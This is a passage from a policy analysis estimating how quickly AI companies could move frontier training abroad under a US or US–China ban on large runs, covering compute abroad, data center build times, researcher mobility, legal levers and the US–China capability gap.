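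| New AI chips | 72% of computing power delivered since 2022 | 0.53 | As many as foreign sites can power | 3–12 months |
| Researchers | 34% of NeurIPS authors, but most people with frontier experience | 0.29 | 5–40% of frontier staff | 6–24 months |
| Capital | 75% of AI venture funding | 0.57 | Most cash that nobody has committed yet | Weeks to a year |

The index for chips assumes that ten countries share the 18% of deliveries that went to neither the United States nor China. The movable shares and most of the times are judgments, but sites would still be the slowest input if the other times were somewhat off. A developer can avoid the wait for a site only by using one that someone else has already built.

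### How much computing power is available abroad

American developers could hardly train in China, so the useful figure is what lies outside both countries. Epoch AI's cluster shares from May 2025 leave about 10% for the rest of the world. Taking 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives:

$$0.10 \times 20 \text{ million} = 2 \text{ million}$$

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at that time. On this estimate, all the AI chips outside the United States and China would be just enough for one American developer.

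The share and the total are from different years, and the share comes from a small sample. If we count only the 16 million that were probably running, the result falls to 1.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI was using.

A forecast measured in electrical power gives a similar result. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, predicts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers at the end of 2026. OpenAI was already renting 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

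The rest of the world's share could also be closer to 20%, because customs records suggest that 18% of AI computing power has gone to other countries since 2022. A 20% share would be 4 million H100-equivalents sold, or 3.2 million running. That is almost as much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind used together, but only about half of what the five best-supplied American developers used.

Recent deliveries point to the lower end. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch AI's data, puts the US share of new computing power at 60–63% in 2022–2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If China received about 10% in that last period, all other countries together received only about 12%.

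OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both continue for a year and the foreign share stays at 10%, OpenAI would overtake the foreign stock, growing from 1.7 million to 6.8 million while the foreign stock grows from 2 million to 6 million.

However, a limit on large runs doesn't force a developer to move all of its computing. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024. Even if all 6.1 million H100-equivalents the five developers used had gone to research, 10% would be about 0.6 million, well below 2 million. The total computing power abroad is enough, but it is scattered and other customers are using it.

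The largest single site therefore matters more than the total. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia should have reached about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. If a developer had the whole site to itself, a run the size of Grok 4 would take:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{490{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.6 \text{ million seconds, or 30 days}$$

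But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues until January 2027, a frontier training run will need about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ calculations, which would take 11 months at Nusajaya and less than 4 months at Colossus 2. Developers publish too little about their recent runs to check this extrapolation.

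Nusajaya's current user would have to agree to leave, but a displaced developer could offer a lot of money. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, almost as much as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### When each way of leaving would work

| Way of leaving | Slowest necessary input | First run above the limit could start | Site as large as the biggest American ones today |
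|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use | A large foreign cluster that its users will give up | 3–9 months | Not until somebody builds one |
| Redirection | A powered site | 6–18 months, at sites already under construction | 3–4.5 years |
| Relocation | A powered site, then a complete team | 6–18 months, at sites already under construction | 3–4.5 years |
| Substitution | Chips in China, and experienced researchers elsewhere | At once, for developers that already have a cluster | Depends on chip supply |

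The 3–9 months for remote use allow for negotiating, moving previous customers out and testing the cluster. If the training run takes 11 months, the developer would have a model of current frontier size 14–20 months after the rule begins, and could have a smaller one within a year.

Redirection takes longer but solves the problem of size. Chip supply wouldn't delay it for long. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That equals all the foreign computing power in the main sum.

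A developer would gain little under this rule by relocating its staff as well. It would lose people who didn't want to move and would still have to wait for the same buildings. Relocating staff becomes attractive only if the law covers companies based in the country wherever they train their models.

### One year or five

A one-year restriction would end before most developers could finish a new data center, and an unusually fast builder would have little time left to train anything. A current-size run at Nusajaya would not finish until after the restriction ended. Most developers would probably wait and start their next large run when it expired.

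A five-year restriction would change the calculation. A site in the United Arab Emirates that took 34 months to reach full capacity could run at that level for the remaining 26 months, while a German site that took 54 months would have only six. The owner could keep using either site after the restriction ended, so even the German one might be worth building.

Five years would also be long enough for redirection to change countries' shares without moving any existing chips. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and expects about 370 by 2031. More than 90% of the 2031 total was therefore still unbuilt when 2026 began. If the United States started with 75% and received only half of the additions, its share would become:

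$$\frac{0.75 \times 30 + 0.50 \times 340}{370} \approx 52\%$$

The forecast puts the US share at a little under 70% if policies stay as they are. In a second scenario, a much more ambitious European program would triple Europe's share to 15%, mostly by reducing the US share. Even if Europe had started in 2026, most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031. The forecast is based on announced projects, some of which will probably never be built.

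If companies expected the next Congress to repeal a five-year ban, they might wait, as they would under a one-year ban. A one-year ban that Congress kept renewing could eventually drive more training abroad, but companies would have lost a year or two before they started building.

### If the rule follows American companies

If the ban covered American companies everywhere, their researchers could still join foreign ones. If 1,500 to 5,000 people have frontier experience, as guessed earlier, losing 5–40% of them in a year would mean 75 to 2,000 departures. Even 75 people could staff two teams the size of DeepSeek's core if they chose the same employers.

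Those employers would also need computing power. American companies account for about 56% of the value of AI data center projects abroad. If they held the same share of the 2 million H100-equivalents, and the law forbade them to rent chips to anyone for large runs, about 0.9 million would remain for the world outside the United States and China. With a 20% foreign share, about 1.8 million would remain.

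*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could, without asking Congress, stop a company from leaving. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, and the president can change which exports need a license. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions with foreigners and freeze assets. Redwood Research thinks these powers would cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

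A company that left without its American assets would lose its weights and its US investors, and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would refuse to serve it. Foreign chipmakers would have to choose between selling to the company and keeping access to American technology. Redwood Research concludes that AI companies can't credibly threaten to leave in order to prevent regulation.

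This argument is strong against a company that tries to become fully independent of the United States, but it applies less well to an American company that stays in the United States and rents a cluster in Malaysia, which the president might be willing to allow. The argument is also somewhat uncertain legally, because the courts have ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed. Redwood Research replies that the tariffs were taxes, whereas this law is meant for outright prohibitions.

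The losses would also matter less under a general ban. Redwood Research assumes a company that gave up its American chips would fall behind its American competitors. If those competitors also had to stop, the departing company would only have to do better than the developers already working abroad.

Researchers can also leave individually, without their company moving. Replying to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that foreign firms such as Mistral already recruit staff from American developers and buy American chips. The US government could require licenses for the chips, but it would have a much harder time stopping a French researcher from returning to France.

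### The same rule in other countries

If the United Kingdom imposed the restriction on its own territory, frontier training would hardly change. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but nearly all of Google's AI data centers are in the United States, according to Redwood Research. The researchers could keep directing their runs from London without interruption. If the law forbade that too, some would have to move to a Google office abroad, which could take a few months to a year because of visas.

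If China banned frontier training, its developers would have fewer ways to move the work abroad. China contains about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the November rule on remote access means its companies could not easily replace them by renting abroad. The Chinese government could also stop a company from leaving. American developers would continue as before, so the ban would remove their closest competitors without slowing progress at the frontier.

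A joint US–China restriction would leave only the 10–20% of computing power that is in other countries. Developers there also have less experience, and made about 15 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025. A new developer there could recruit staff while building a cluster, but it would still need 3–4.5 years to match the size of today's largest, and the United States could withhold the chips.

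The two governments would also have to cover their own companies abroad, or an American developer could still rent Nusajaya. They would have to choose the limit carefully too. Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, about one-seventeenth of the limit, so its developer, Moonshot AI, could legally keep training models of that size.

### Companies that changed country, and one that didn't

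Manus, an AI start-up with a Chinese founding team, is the best recent test of whether a company can escape its home government's control by moving abroad. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the US Treasury questioned a $75 million investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark, and that Manus left for Singapore very soon afterwards, in mid-2025. The Chinese government reportedly approved the move. Less than six months later, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion.

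In April 2026, China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to cancel the sale. *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026) reports that the government feared losing technology and talent to the United States and planned to stop Chinese tech companies from accepting American capital without approval.

Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore, but both complied when China blocked their deal. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta had barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems since the beginning of June. By August, Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

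Manus moved quickly because it didn't have to bring a large training cluster. Moving gave it much less independence than it may have expected. Chinese companies in Singapore now have to assume that China's limits still apply to them, and Semafor adds that the same is true of American limits. A US law that still applied to companies after they moved abroad could work similarly, provided that the government could still put pressure on the people involved or their business partners.

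Some analysts blame Manus for selling to Meta so soon. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies normally use Singapore as part of a long-term strategy and that Manus moved too late. If she is right, another firm could leave China successfully by going earlier and avoiding an American buyer. But the Chinese government allowed the move and objected to the sale, so the case can't show how the government would have treated a frontier developer that only wanted to train in Singapore.

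The closest American case is Anthropic. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. The designation would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and other defense contractors. Some Europeans suggested that it move to Europe.

Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argues that moving Anthropic to Europe is unrealistic. Europe's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total, while Anthropic was getting about a million from a single Amazon project. The most ambitious French project, planned at one gigawatt, had not got beyond a preliminary agreement. Leicht expected the EU's planned large AI clusters to start operating in 2028 at the earliest. He also thought the US government would cut Anthropic off from its American data centers if it moved.

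Leicht's other reason was that Anthropic wanted to go public before OpenAI, and a move would have delayed the listing and sent the company to a weaker stock market. Anthropic stayed and listed on Nasdaq in November. That fits Leicht's prediction, but there is no sign that Anthropic tried to leave, so the outcome is weak evidence about what would have happened if it had.

Leicht's case, like Redwood Research's, depends partly on domestic competition. Anthropic would fall too far behind if it lost two years while OpenAI kept training. But a ban on large training runs would stop OpenAI too, and a smaller French cluster might then be the best option for either company. Leicht's figures for European computing power would still rule out a quick move, but his argument about competitors would be much weaker.

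Leicht recommends that allied countries get American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business abroad, step by step. Governments could start with contracts for public services and the military, then offer tax breaks, faster data center permits and copyright rules at least as liberal as America's. They could also encourage their pension funds to invest. In return, the host country would gain tax revenue and could shut down the local data center if the developer broke its promises. He advises against a public offer, because Anthropic would have to reject it and the US government might retaliate.

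If allies followed this advice for several years, the estimates above would be too long, because an American developer with a large foreign branch could shift its biggest training runs there in a few months. The time needed to leave therefore depends on what companies have already built abroad when the government announces the restriction, and they may build more if they expect it.

### Does concentration make a restriction workable?

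The case for a restriction is that American developers would have nowhere abroad to do their largest training runs for years, and the government could extend that period by refusing chip licenses. If companies can't leave, the government doesn't have to weaken a rule to keep them.

Supporters also argue that China would slow down if the United States did. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. It concludes that China couldn't keep up without American help. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. Better enforcement could reduce that share, but it couldn't reverse the months China had already gained by using the chips.

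The opposing case is that nobody has to move, because Chinese developers already have chips, researchers and customers. They would need only a few months to catch up with the last American model, and could use any months after that to take the lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." On this view, the United States would give up its lead without making anybody safer.

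Chinese models have also become useful for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them, and a ban on training in the United States couldn't take them back.

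How quickly Chinese developers would catch up depends partly on how one measures the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 finding that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The finding uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

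Individual scores suggest a somewhat longer delay. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released eight months earlier) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released five months earlier). The uncertainty is large, with a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6.

Public tests may make open models look too good, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month gap would become nearly eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap a little, because testers sometimes run the Chinese models through outside companies that don't serve them at full quality.

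The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions a joint US–UK assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A government worried mainly about AI hacking would therefore have more time than the overall index suggests.

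Catching up seems to take less computing power than one might expect. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly more than Grok 4's 147.4 six months earlier, with about one-eightieth of the training compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, the comparison suggests that Chinese developers would not need a data center like Colossus 2 to match last year's American models.

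Followers save computing power partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power would normally give the United States a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If American developers stopped releasing stronger models, followers would have nothing new to distill.

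This estimate depends on the 16-fold advantage, which is higher than most. The customs data give a ratio of about 7 to 1. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, as it should when computing power grows exponentially, the expected lead without distillation would be:

$$13 \times \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 16} \approx 9 \text{ months}$$

Distillation would then explain only about 2.5 months of the difference from the observed lead, and Chinese developers would slow down less when it stopped. The higher ratio may come from counting chips by owner. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies own about 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which gives a ratio of 14 to 1. For training, which chips Chinese developers can use matters more than who legally owns them.

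Chinese developers would probably need 4–13 months to match the last American model. Going well beyond it would be harder. If their computing power tripled every year, they would need 1.8 to 2.5 years to reach what the United States has today, depending on whether it now has 7 or 16 times as much as they do. If their computing power only doubled every year, they would need 2.8 to 4 years. They could overtake American models sooner by finding better methods.

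A restriction that applied only within the United States would therefore delay the frontier by perhaps a year. By then, Chinese developers would have nearly matched the last American model, and American companies would be partway through their first large training runs abroad. If the restriction also covered American companies abroad and limited the supply of chips to the developers replacing them, the delay could extend to several years, mainly because sites take time to build and China is short of chips.

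Whether that counts as success depends on what the restriction is for. Someone who wants more time to make the most capable systems safe can accept China catching up with an existing model, but someone who wants the United States to keep its lead can't, and would have a reason to restrict training only if China did the same.
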